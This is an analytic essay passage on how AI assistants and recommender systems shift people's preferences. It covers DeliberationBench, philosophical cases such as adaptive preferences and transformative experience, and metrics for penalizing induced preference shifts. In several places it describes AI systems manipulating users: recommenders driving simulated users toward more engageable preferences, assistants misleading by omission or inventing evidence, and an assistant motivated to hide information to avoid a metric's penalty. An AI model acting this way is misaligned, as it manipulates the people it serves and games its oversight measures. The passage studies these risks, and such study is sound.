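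Older research suggests that people are better able to drop a false impression when they are told how such impressions survive. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them made-up scores. Even after learning that the scores were invented, people given high scores rated their ability higher than people given low scores did. The effect largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained that impressions tend to outlive the evidence for them. So telling Lena only that the manufacturer paid the assistant may not be enough. She may also need to hear that she can go on liking the brand after she has discounted the reason for liking it.

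The failed warnings do not show that people approved of the change, even though they learned of the bias and kept their new opinions. A change may outlast disclosure for at least three other reasons. The person may not believe that the influence worked on her, as most of the writers did not. She may not remember what she thought before, and so be unable to return to it. Or she may dislike the change but be unable to undo it, like someone with an advertising jingle stuck in her head. People may also approve of a change that does not last. A man may be glad that a reminder got him to exercise and still stop within a month. Dolan's account does not mention whether the writers were asked if they approved of their shift.

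The second experiment would have been a good place to test for endorsement, because the researchers knew what each person had thought weeks earlier. They could have shown a participant both answers, say a 2 from before and a 3 from after, explained how the tool had worked, and asked which answer should stand as her opinion. If she chose the 2, the shift had persisted without her endorsement. Some people would defend the 3 out of pride, because they like to seem consistent. The researchers could have reduced this problem by showing the earlier answer first to half of the participants and the later answer first to the rest, without saying which was which until they had chosen.

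### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

Another approach compares the AI's influence with a process that many people already accept, instead of asking individuals whether they approve. In a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of citizens about policies. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the resulting changes of opinion as a standard for language models. People who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to form an opinion on it.

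*DeliberationBench* used 65 policy proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals ranged from a wealth tax and photo identification for voters to whether chatbots should imitate humans. It recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models were not told to persuade, and according to the paper's supplement, the only instruction to a model that discussed policy was to keep its name and maker secret. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

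The researchers compared how far each proposal's average rating moved after the chats with how far it had moved in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chats too. The association was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the others (p = 0.02). It also held separately for supporters of each party and for people with different starting opinions. The six models had similar effects, although participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

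The association was not significant among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.26 and p = 0.46). Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that discussing the topic caused the pattern. That is probably right, but the travel group was only about a third as large as the other, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. As with the warning in the sitcom experiment, a direct test of the difference between the two groups would be more convincing.

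Unlike deliberation in the polls, the chats did not bring people's views closer together. Deliberation reduced the standard deviation of people's ratings by 0.13, while the chats increased it by 0.10 to 0.11, though this increase was not significantly larger than the one in the travel group. Deliberation also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chats left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, but they did not test this.

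An average can hide a great deal about the people in it. Here are four invented participants rating a proposal to build new nuclear plants:

| Participant | Before | After a deliberative poll | After talking to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Dev | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| **Average** | **5** | **6** | **6** |

The average rises by one point in both cases. In the poll, it rises mainly because sceptics become more favourable to the proposal, perhaps after questioning an expert about waste. With the chatbot, it rises because people who already liked nuclear power become more confident in their view, while Ana moves the other way. A benchmark that compared only the averages would find a perfect match. Hewitt and colleagues also checked their results by starting opinion, which makes such a sharp contrast unlikely in their data. But even within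 a group of supporters, some may have changed because they learned something and others because they enjoyed being agreed with.

Even if everyone had moved by the same amount in both settings, they might have moved for different reasons. Chloe could go from 6 to 7 because an expert explained how reactors store their waste, or because a chatbot praised her good sense. Hewitt and colleagues say that matching outcomes do not imply matching mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the polls. Deliberation does not work by reasoning alone either. People in a small group may go along with the most confident speaker, and somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials.

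A mismatch between a model and a poll is equally ambiguous, because the model might give people accurate information that the poll's organisers left out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend looking closely at any proposal on which the two move people's views in opposite directions, especially if the model's direction benefits the company that made it. Such a benefit is a realistic possibility, since six of their twelve topics concern how chatbots should behave.

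The benchmark can therefore flag a model whose influence on the public looks suspicious, but it can't show that the model's influence on Chloe was legitimate. Hewitt and colleagues asked participants to say whether the conversation had changed their views and to explain their answer in their own words. About 44 percent said it had. A follow-up could give those people the opposing arguments, show them how the model replied to people who disagreed with them, and ask whether they would keep their new rating.

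## Cases where the line blurs

Chloe's answer would show whether she endorses her new rating. The researchers would still have to find out whether her beliefs had changed, whether the weights she gives to different attributes had changed, and whether the chatbot had given her reasons. In some cases the answers to these four questions are unclear or pull in different directions. The likeliest answers for six such cases are:

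| Case | Did beliefs change? | Did weights change? | Did the process give reasons? | Who endorses the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recommender leads a listener into jazz | Yes, he knows what it is like | Perhaps | Partly | He does, but only afterwards |
| An assistant reminds a traveller of a fee she knew about | No | No | Yes | She does, before and after |
| A man stops eating meat | After statistics, yes | After an argument, arguably | Yes, though footage also causes disgust | He does, afterwards |
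| A job site never shows a woman engineering jobs, and she stops wanting one | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | She does, while she doesn't know the cause |
| A man becomes a father | Yes | Yes | Partly | Often only the later self |
| A man asks an assistant to help him enjoy running | A little | Perhaps | Mostly not | He does, before and after |

### Learning to like jazz

Kanwal and Tran observe that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a single weekend. Suppose this happens to Marcus with jazz. He may have found out that he likes jazz, or the recommendations may have made him like it.

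People can find out that they like something without hearing any argument for it. *Becoming a Vampire* (L. A. Paul, 2014) and a related talk discuss experiences from which people learn what they could not have learned in any other way. One example is tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people call the king of fruits and others compare to eating vanilla ice cream beside a sewer. A newcomer has to take a bite to find out whether she will like it. Her change of mind is information-driven, although it involves hardly any reasoning, because the bite is better evidence than any description and she cares about pleasant flavours exactly as much as before.

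If jazz were like durian, a few tracks would show Marcus whether he liked it, and further tracks would make little difference. If his liking grows with every hour of listening, it is tempting to conclude that the recommender trained him. But it could also grow because he is learning to hear more in the music, such as how a soloist varies the tune. Stigler and Becker's consumption capital was an ability of this kind. The three explanations make different predictions:

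| | He found out that he likes it | He learned to hear more in it | He grew fond of what was familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As he listens more** | His liking settles after a few tracks | It rises for a long time | It rises, then levels off or falls |
| **Jazz he has never heard** | He likes much of it | He likes good playing more than poor playing | He likes whatever resembles the tracks he knows |
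| **After months without jazz** | He still likes it | He still likes it, though his ear may be rusty | His liking fades |

An experiment on paintings suggests how to tell the last two explanations apart. In a study published in 2013, Aaron Meskin and colleagues repeatedly showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, whose cosy landscapes critics tend to despise, and by the admired Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often students had seen the Kinkades, the less they liked them, but their liking for the Millais paintings did not fall in the same way. If only familiarity had mattered, students should have come to like both painters more. Repeated looking apparently taught them something about the paintings. Researchers could likewise play Marcus first-rate and mediocre jazz equally often and see whether his liking for the two diverges.

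Suppose that it does, and that he has learned to hear more. His case still differs from that of the woman who tried durian. She would have enjoyed the fruit at any time, and tasting it only showed her this. Marcus would not have enjoyed a long saxophone solo on Friday, but by Sunday he did, because he had spent the weekend listening. He now correctly believes that he likes jazz, but the listening caused him to like it as well as showing him that he does.

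Marcus's change therefore counts as learning if it passes the tests in the table, though it is hard to say whether he learned a fact. An ability to enjoy something is neither a belief nor a basic preference. He also could not have endorsed his new taste beforehand, since he did not know what it would be like. At most, he could have agreed to keep listening and see what happened.

### Reminding someone of what she knows

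Priya is booking a flight. Airline A charges €60 and airline B charges €90. She knows that A also charges €45 for a suitcase, and she always takes one, but the fee has slipped her mind. Her AI assistant reminds her, and she books B.

Suppose an AI system reminds a traveler of a luggage fee she already knew about. She learns nothing new, and she cares about money and luggage as much as she did before. The reminder still gives her a reason, because the fee is relevant to her choice. If asked beforehand, she would have wanted the reminder, and she is glad of it afterwards. So an AI system can influence someone through reasons without giving them new information.

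Reminders can also mislead by omission. Suppose flight B lands at an airport from which the train into town costs €25, while flight A lands within walking distance of Priya's hotel. She knows this too, but the assistant doesn't mention it.

| What she has in mind | Cost of flying with A | Cost of flying with B |
|---|---|---|
| The fares | €60 | €90 |
| The fares and the suitcase fee | €105 | €90 |
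| The fares, the suitcase fee and the train | €105 | €115 |

She would book A if she had every cost in mind, and also if nobody had reminded her of anything. The assistant led her to the worse choice by mentioning one fact that was true, relevant and already known to her.

A fixed-facts question would list all the costs, so Priya would choose A both before and after the reminder. Her answers would correctly show that neither her beliefs nor her weights had changed. But they wouldn't reveal the assistant's effect, because a question that lists the facts is itself a reminder. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare her answer with what she actually books.

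Some ways of directing attention give people no reason for their choice. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a civil servant who lists the healthy dishes first on a library cafeteria's menu. The idea comes from experiments by Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji, in which people tended to choose the first of two products they saw in quick succession. A dish's position on the menu is no evidence about the dish. A customer who wants to live a long time may be glad he had the salad, although he chose it for a poor reason. Pettigrew points out that people followed the order in these experiments when they had no strong preference beforehand. If a customer has no preference between the dishes, the menu can hardly help him act on one.

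A lasting change in attention is harder to classify. On Dietrich and List's theory, a person's preferences change when a property starts to motivate her. If Priya thinks about suitcase fees for a week and then forgets them, it would be odd to say that she came to care about them. But if she still compares luggage rules years after the last reminder, even for trips on which she takes only a small bag, she does seem to care. Passing attention doesn't become caring in any particular month, so the classification depends on when someone checks.

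### Three ways to stop eating meat

Suppose Daniel stops eating meat after reading statistics showing that most of the chickens sold in his supermarket lived in crowded sheds, not outdoors as he had assumed. If he always cared about animals' suffering, only his beliefs have changed. One could check this by asking him whether he would eat a chicken that had lived well and died painlessly. If he would, and would have said so before, his basic preferences are the same.

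Now suppose that Daniel knew the statistics all along, and a chatbot points out that he would never let anyone treat a dog the way some farms treat pigs. He can't think of a difference between dogs and pigs that would justify it. He has learned no new fact about farming. If he were asked a question that stipulated the facts, he would answer it differently after the argument than before, so by that test his weights have changed. As with the woman who came to care about farm animals, a follower of Hume could reply that Daniel had the concern all along and had only overlooked what followed from it.

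Both descriptions fit, since people often fail to notice what their own concerns imply. Choosing between them would require knowing whether someone already cares about something he has never connected with his other concerns, and there is no agreed way to tell. The process is easier to judge. Daniel could have rejected the argument by naming a relevant difference between the animals, so it influenced him through reasons he could assess.

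Finally, suppose Daniel watches distressing footage from a farm. Film can be good evidence, because it shows what a crowded shed is like more exactly than any figure. But campaigners may have filmed the worst farm they could find, in which case he will be misled unless he allows for it, as Lena was when she saw only the favourable reviews. Blood also disgusts people whether or not an animal suffered. One could show Daniel a film of a butcher cutting up a pig that had lived well. If this also puts him off meat, disgust was at least part of the reason the farm footage affected him.

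In a study published in 2021, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer had 730 students in philosophy classes read an argument for vegetarianism and discuss it in small groups. Half of the students also watched an advocacy video that included footage of factory farms. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the video made no detectable difference.

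The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 113 of the students. Across all 113, meat fell from 30 to 23 percent of purchases, and the fall was possibly larger among those who had seen the video. The footage did not detectably change students' opinions beyond what the argument had done. It may have changed what they bought, though it is hard to be sure with so few students. Everyone read the argument, so the results don't show what footage does by itself, and no group received only statistics.

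A sound argument can still do harm. A teenager recovering from an eating disorder might follow every step of the argument against eating meat and come away with one more rule about what she must not eat. She would have responded to good reasons, but a friend who knew her history would have avoided the subject.

Daniel endorses the change and now finds his old attitude to meat repugnant. Pettigrew holds that people should normally give some weight to the values of their past selves, but none to values they now find morally abhorrent, and he uses a past taste for meat as an example. This seems right for Daniel, but a convert in any direction could claim the same exemption. After his conversion to conspiracy theories, Bob may find his former trust in the authorities abhorrent, and could then ignore his earlier self, who never wanted to see such material. To decide whether the earlier self's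 objection counts, we need a view about which self was right, and the four questions do not provide one.

### Sour grapes

Ines trained as an engineer and is looking for work on a job-search website. The site's software has learned that women with profiles like hers seldom click on engineering jobs, so it stops showing her those jobs. A year later she works in an office and says she never really wanted to be an engineer.

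In philosophy, an adaptive preference is one that adjusts to what a person can have. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, illustrates it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour, without noticing that he has adjusted his preference. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this adjustment as a reaction to the painful tension people feel when they can't fulfil a desire.

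Taken literally, the fable of the fox and the grapes describes a change in belief. In La Fontaine's version, the fox says the grapes are too green, but he still likes sweet grapes and would want these if he thought they were ripe. Elster opens his discussion with the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's conclusion would be good Buddhism if it did not rest on an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist fox would admit that the grapes were sweet and stop wanting them anyway.

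Ines's case is less clear than the fox's, because the fox knows the grapes are out of reach, whereas Ines doesn't know the site is hiding jobs from her. She might have inferred that no engineering firm was hiring people like her, which would be reasonable if the site showed her every suitable job. She might also have stopped thinking about engineering because nothing reminded her of it. Elster's explanation applies only if she came to believe she couldn't have an engineering job and then thought less of it to ease the disappointment.

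Adjusting one's preferences to one's circumstances can be wise. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner whose knees fail does well to stop longing for marathons and take up swimming. Elster does not object to this kind of adjustment either. He contrasts the fox in the sour grapes fable with people who deliberately shape their wants to fit their possibilities, which he calls "character planning". Planners tend to think better of what they can have, while the fox thinks worse of what he can't have, often more than he needs to.

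Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to say what distinguishes adaptive preferences from those people deliberately cultivate. He argues that conscious choice can't be the whole difference, because people form most of their preferences unconsciously, including the wish to sleep, and nothing is wrong with those. Approving of one's own preferences isn't enough to distinguish them either. Colburn takes from Marilyn Friedman the example of a wife raised to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. That wish may itself have adapted to a society that gave independent women few options.

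Colburn answers that the explanation for an adaptive preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. If the fox realised that he thought the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could no longer hold that belief for that reason. The runner can know that he swims because of his knees and still want to swim.

This suggests a test for Ines. Someone could tell her what the site did and show her the engineering jobs. If she wants one again, her contentment depended on not knowing. Elster draws a similar line between adaptation and learning, since a return to the old circumstances tends to undo an adaptation but not a lesson. If she still prefers the office, the result is harder to interpret. She may have discovered that office work suits her, or she may have lost an ambition she would have kept if the site had shown her the jobs from the beginning. Finding out would require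 comparing her with similar women who saw the jobs all along.

The wisdom of accepting what one can't have doesn't excuse the site, because Ines might have got an engineering job if she had seen one advertised. The runner's knees, by contrast, had put marathons out of reach. Ines's later satisfaction doesn't excuse the site either. Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on how AI systems may influence people, and one is that the person should not regret the path from the standpoint of her final preferences. The site would meet that condition, because Ines no longer wants the career. Their proposal could rule out the site only through another limit, such as the one on how well grounded people's beliefs are.

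### Becoming someone else

The title of Paul's chapter refers to a thought experiment in which all of someone's friends have become vampires. They love it and recommend it, but say nobody can understand what it is like while still human. She therefore can't decide by imagining the two lives and picking the better one. Her friends' enthusiasm doesn't help much, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

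Paul thinks some real choices have the same structure. A man deaf from birth who is considering a cochlear implant doesn't know what hearing will be like for him, and hearing could change how he lives and what matters to him. Many people considering having a first child are in a similar position. Paul calls such experiences transformative, meaning that they teach a person something only the experience can teach and also change what the person cares about most.

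Eating a durian for the first time teaches people something without changing their priorities, but having a child usually teaches them something and changes their priorities at once. A father learns what it is like to love his daughter by coming to love her, so he could not have gained the knowledge without the new priorities. We could roughly estimate how much the listening tests and the logo each contributed to Lena's change of mind by asking what each would have done alone. The father's change can't be separated into parts like this, so although both his beliefs and his basic preferences changed, there is no answer to how much of his new outlook came from learning.

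Critics reply that people can know more beforehand than Paul allows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman says that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence about parenthood. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination could build on babysitting to imagine parenthood. Sarah Moss considers what statistics can tell a pregnant woman. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, she might conclude that she has an even chance of finding it so. But if only a tenth of mothers who decline an epidural say this, and she may decline one, she can't rely on the figure of one half.

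An AI assistant could collect a lot of such evidence for someone who wants advice. But even a perfect forecast would not settle whether he should judge the outcome by his current priorities or his later ones. Paul suggests that he ask himself whether he wants to discover who he will become.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew tries to stay closer to ordinary decision theory. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. The present self evaluates each outcome by taking a weighted sum of the values these selves place on it. People must normally give every self some weight, but they may give less to a future self they hardly recognise as themselves.

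In his later paper, Pettigrew applies this to two men considering adopting a child. Each gives three quarters of the weight to his present self and one quarter to his future self. Each man's values will stay the same if he doesn't adopt.

| | Parenthood, as he values it now | Parenthood, as he will value it once he is a father | Weighted value of parenthood | Value of staying childless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
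| Happy parent | 8 | 128 | ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 | 120 |

By this calculation, the happy parent should adopt despite now preferring to stay childless, and the unhappy parent should not adopt despite wanting to. The unhappy parent's case is a problem for any rule that accepts a change whenever the person approves of it both before and after. Before adopting, he values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. As a father, he values parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He would approve of adopting at both times, even though it takes him from a life he valued at 120 to one he values at 12.

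Pettigrew's method handles the unhappy parent well, but its result for the happy parent depends almost entirely on the figure of 128. With that figure, adopting comes out ahead as long as the future self gets more than one thirtieth of the weight. The calculation also assumes that a father's 128 and a childless man's 12 are on the same scale, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this. An assistant trying to get the man to adopt could make the method favor adoption just by predicting that he would be happy enough as a father.

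Pettigrew also points out that many people have never settled how much weight to give their future selves. An assistant might settle it for them. If it keeps inviting a man to picture his daughter's first day at school, he may come to identify with the father he could be and give that self more weight, even if the assistant says nothing false.

Transformation can also be gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is love, which may begin with small events such as a smile and a cup of coffee. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up over long periods. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot for company may likewise never have faced a decision about it that they could have thought over. This is a reason to ask people at intervals about their use of such a system, while they can still remember what they wanted from it.

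### Asking for a new taste

Sam hates running and asks an AI assistant to help him enjoy it. The assistant plans short runs, slow enough for him to chat, saves his favourite podcast for them and praises him when he gets home. After three months he looks forward to his runs.

Some of this may be learning. In 2011 Matthew Ruby and colleagues reported that people underestimate how much they will enjoy exercise, apparently because they think mainly about the unpleasant first few minutes. Sam may have found out that the twentieth minute is better than he expected. But the podcast and the praise work by association and are not evidence about running, so the process was largely non-rational. Sam endorsed it before it began and still does. He had known for years that running would do him good, but knowing this had not made him like it, so he asked for a different kind of help.

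It matters that Sam already wanted to be someone who enjoys running, because it means he doesn't need to rely on how he will feel later. Pettigrew discusses a form of reasoning that Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" and argues is unreliable. People use it, for instance, when they leave a warm sofa to go for a run. In Pettigrew's version of one of Harman's cases, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she had it, but this gives her no good reason not to wait.

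Colburn mentions a more extreme possibility. A person who fails to reshape his own character might knowingly ask an expert in covert influence to do it, without learning what methods the expert will use. Sam could likewise tell the assistant to choose whatever methods work and not tell him what they are. On Colburn's account, this could support Sam's autonomy as long as he would still approve, on reflection, of the character he is aiming for, even though we would call it manipulation if we looked only at the methods.

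Sam's permission covers only what he asked for, which didn't include becoming attached to a brand of shoe or feeling ashamed whenever he misses a day. He also asked to enjoy running, so if he ends up running without pleasure on an injured ankle, the assistant has given him the drive to run but not the enjoyment. To notice this, the assistant would have to ask him how the runs feel as well as count them.

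In the third week, Sam might tell the assistant to stop. He might be feeling the reluctance he wanted help with, or he might have given running a fair trial and found it dull. Alice told her assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food, but Sam gave no such instruction, so his assistant should stop. If he had wanted protection against his own moods, he could have agreed with the assistant at the start that a request to stop would take effect the next day. He could then withdraw a request made on a wet morning, and a considered change of mind would be delayed by only a day.

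## Measuring a system's influence without penalizing what people learn

Sam can tell his assistant how the runs feel, but a company with millions of users can't ask each of them how its recommender system has changed them. It would have to estimate this from its records, preferably before releasing the system. Any such estimate compares people's preferences with a baseline, the course those preferences would have taken without the system. If the company counts every departure from the baseline as harm, it will also count learning as harm.

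### Forecasting where a recommender takes its users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a method two years before the paper that introduced Bob and Diana. The method trains a neural network to estimate what a user will prefer next, using logs from existing recommenders that record the items each user saw and the one they picked. The logs don't record preferences, so the method assumes that people choose by the logit rule. This rule converts the network's estimated preferences into a prediction of the user's next pick, and training adjusts the network to make these predictions match the actual picks.

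To test a new recommender, a program lets it choose items for a simulated user. A network predicts which item the user would pick, the program adds that item to the user's history, and the recommender chooses again. Many such runs give a forecast of how the new recommender would change people's preferences. Since earlier recommenders may already have changed some users' preferences, another network uses their later picks to estimate what they preferred at the start.

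Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the forecast with the preferences of an "omniscient" user, who could take in all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the researchers instead use people who receive random recommendations, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. A random feed still influences people, but not in a direction that serves the recommender.

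They measure the distance from natural shifts by valuing each pick twice:

distance = sum over all picks of (value to the user as the system has changed them − value to the same user after random recommendations)

An item's value is a sum over its features, as with the headphones and Lena. A large distance means people are enjoying things that appeal to them mainly because the system changed those people.

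A company can subtract this distance from the score it trains the recommender to raise. Carroll and colleagues also subtract the distance from the user's initial preferences. In their experiments, they averaged three scores for the same picks, based on the user's current, initial and natural preferences. This is equivalent to subtracting a third of each distance.

### Results with simulated users

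The experiments used only simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle. Most started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose more predictably when their preferences were near 80 or, especially, 270 degrees, so that a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting preferences there. With random recommendations, preferences mostly drifted toward 80 degrees.

The researchers compared short-sighted recommenders, which optimized only the next pick, with reinforcement learning recommenders, which learned by trial and error to raise the total over a whole run.

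| Recommender | Engagement | Same picks, judged by initial preferences | Same picks, judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by driving users toward 270 degrees. The negative score in the last column means that if these users had received random recommendations instead, they would on balance have disliked what they picked. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent and brought the two valuations of the picks much closer together, to 5.28 and 4.57.

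These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which a company could not safely do with real people. When the researchers trained them on the learned user model instead, the results were similar. Engagement was 6.40 without the penalty and 5.48 with it, and the scores by natural preferences were −1.83 and 4.43. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's score by natural preferences, putting it at 1.48 instead of −1.83, so a company relying on it would have thought the recommendations suited its users' natural preferences. The model still ranked the penalized recommender higher.

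The test favoured the method in other ways too. Half of the logs came from a recommender that showed a random assortment 80% of the time, whereas commercial logs probably contain far less data resembling the baseline. The researchers also built the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from changing people. The results show that the method can detect and reduce such influence under these conditions, but not how much real recommenders exert.

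Even a perfect forecast of natural preferences could be a poor guide. In their later paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that following it rules out helping people to improve on what they would have become anyway. Following it can also reward harmful influence. Derek would go on dreaming of being a poet if nobody interfered, so a system that scored outcomes by his natural preferences would push him into a life he would hate.

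### What the metric does to Lena

The simulated users' preferences changed partly because of a belief about what they would be shown. After seeing a feed full of one kind of item, they expected more of the same and came to like it more, much as Ines may have lost interest in engineering when the job site stopped showing it. But they never learned anything about the items themselves. The researchers acknowledge that real people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world.

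Since choices alone don't separate beliefs from weights, a network that learns from them will record Lena's new opinion of B's sound as a stronger preference for B. Suppose random recommendations would have left B's value to her unchanged at 5.4. If she reads the listening tests, B rises to 7.0 and the metric penalizes the assistant by 1.6. If the logo changes her weights instead, B rises to 6.2 and the penalty is 0.8. The metric penalizes the informed switch twice as heavily as the one caused by the logo, so an assistant trained to avoid the penalty would have a reason to hide the tests.

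The omniscient baseline would not have this flaw. If Lena had taken in all the available content, she would have read the tests, and B would be worth 7.0 to her without any help. The penalty on learning arises when the baseline is instead someone who sees random items and may never come across the tests.

### A repaired metric

We can restore some of what was lost by asking what Lena would choose if she knew the facts and still had her old weights. The repaired penalty is the size of the difference between her actual lead for B and the lead implied by the true facts and her old weights. It depends on how good B really sounds:

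| What happened | B's true sound score | Her lead for B | Lead implied by true facts and old weights | Original penalty | Repaired penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She read genuine tests | 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| The logo moved her weights | 5 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Both | 7 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| The assistant invented the tests | 5 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The logo moved her weights, and the assistant withheld genuine tests | 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

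The repair works in the first four rows. It stops penalizing Lena's learning, and it penalizes the invented tests as heavily as the logo. In the last row, two faults cancel out. Lena underrates B's sound and has come to care more about prestige, and by coincidence she ends up with the lead she would have had if she were well informed and had kept her old weights.

A fixed-facts question that uses the true scores separates the two faults. If she were asked to assume that B scores 7 for sound, she would favour B by 2.2. She would have favoured it by 1.4 with her old weights, so the change in weights adds 0.8. Her ignorance then lowers B's actual lead by 0.8. Adding the sizes of the two errors gives a penalty of 1.6 and leaves the other rows unchanged.

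This fix requires someone to know the facts. A blind test can establish how most listeners rate B, but there is no comparable test for whether a wealth tax is fair. A shop that filled in the scores itself would be tempted to give B a 7. The metric also penalizes an assistant that does nothing if Lena already believed B was a 5 and it deserves a 7. That may be reasonable for an assistant whose job is to inform her, but the metric no longer measures the assistant's influence.

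The company also has to learn Lena's old weights by asking her fixed-facts questions before she starts using the assistant. Using people's old weights as the standard penalizes every welcome change of taste, including Sam's new enjoyment of running and a woman's concern for farm animals, which she acquired through argument. We could exempt changes that people request in advance, as Sam did, but that would not cover the woman's change, because she did not request it.

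Finally, the repaired metric compares only end points and doesn't account for how Lena reached them. If the assistant made up a listening test whose result happened to match the real test's, the penalty would be zero.

### Other rules for acceptable influence

An alternative rule judges outcomes by correct beliefs, as Carroll and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper, but uses the person's current weights. It would not have penalized Sam's assistant. It would also discourage the invented tests, because with the true facts B trails A by 0.2. But it does nothing about the logo, because once Lena's weights have moved, she prefers B by 1.4 even when she knows all the facts, and the assistant gets credit for satisfying her. The rule therefore protects people from deception but not from influence on their tastes. Like the repaired metric, it also needs an authority on the facts.

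Another approach is the rule that left only inaction in Bob's case. It gives each version of a person, including every version the system could bring about, a veto over any way of acting that the version would rate below inaction. Carroll and colleagues call the ways of acting that pass "unambiguously desirable". Among these, they look for one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

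Suppose Lena is about to buy speakers E because she has confused them with D. With her own weights, D is worth 6.0 and E 4.8, so the assistant should point out the mistake. But the assistant could also have changed her weights to 0.4 and 0.6, which would make E worth 6.4 to her and D 4.0. The Lena with those weights would veto the correction, even if the assistant never intended to change them.

The veto can also block learning. Before Lena reads the listening tests, she values B at 5.4 and A at 5.6, so that version of her would object to ending up with B. She might still want to see the tests. Suppose she thinks B's sound is equally likely to be a 3 or a 7. If the tests show a 7, she will buy B, which will be worth 7.0 to her. If they show a 3, she will keep A, worth 5.6. On average she expects 6.3 with the tests and 5.6 without them. The rule would allow the assistant to show her the tests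 if each version of her rated the prospect of being informed, instead of rating the final purchase by its current beliefs.

Carroll and colleagues recognise that their rule is very cautious, and suggest that if it allows only inaction, designers should consider whether to build the system. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies the rule, so the rule would often lead to inaction in practice. They prefer to allow influence within limits. They represent beliefs and preferences separately, so Lena's better-informed opinion of B need not count as a change in her preferences.

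Their two limits on preferences apply to the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and those expected with a baseline that suits the setting, such as a human tutor for a tutoring program. One limit caps the gap at every moment, and the other caps the sum of the gaps over time. A further condition requires that factual errors in beliefs that affect preferences not be expected to grow.

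Applied to the weight Lena gives to sound, a cap of 0.1 lets the assistant show her the logo once, which lowers the weight from 0.80 to 0.72 under Curmei and colleagues' exposure rule. A second showing would lower it to about 0.65 and exceed the cap. The cap limits how far the weight can be from its baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. It would allow a change of 0.09 whether that took a year or an afternoon. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the gap can grow from one day to the next.

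The limit on the sum restricts lasting changes the most. A constant gap of 0.08 reaches a limit of 4 in 50 days, while a gap of 0.4 that disappears after a week adds only 2.8. This makes sense for an unwanted habit, but not for a student who has come to like mathematics, unless the baseline tutor would have had the same effect. The gap also compares averages over possible outcomes, so opposite changes can cancel out. If the system were equally likely to raise Lena's weight on sound to 1.0 or lower it to 0.6, the average would stay at 0.8 and the gap would be zero.

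Kanwal and Tran offer their limits as a sketch, without data, and leave their sizes open. They add that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where people's existing course already reflects harm, such as addiction. These are the results for four cases, assuming that B's true sound score is 7 in the first and 5 in the next two:

| Rule | Lena reads genuine tests | The logo moves her weights | The assistant invents tests | Sam comes to enjoy running |
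|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural shifts | Penalty | Smaller penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Repaired metric | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Correct beliefs, current weights | Allowed | Allowed | Discouraged | Allowed |
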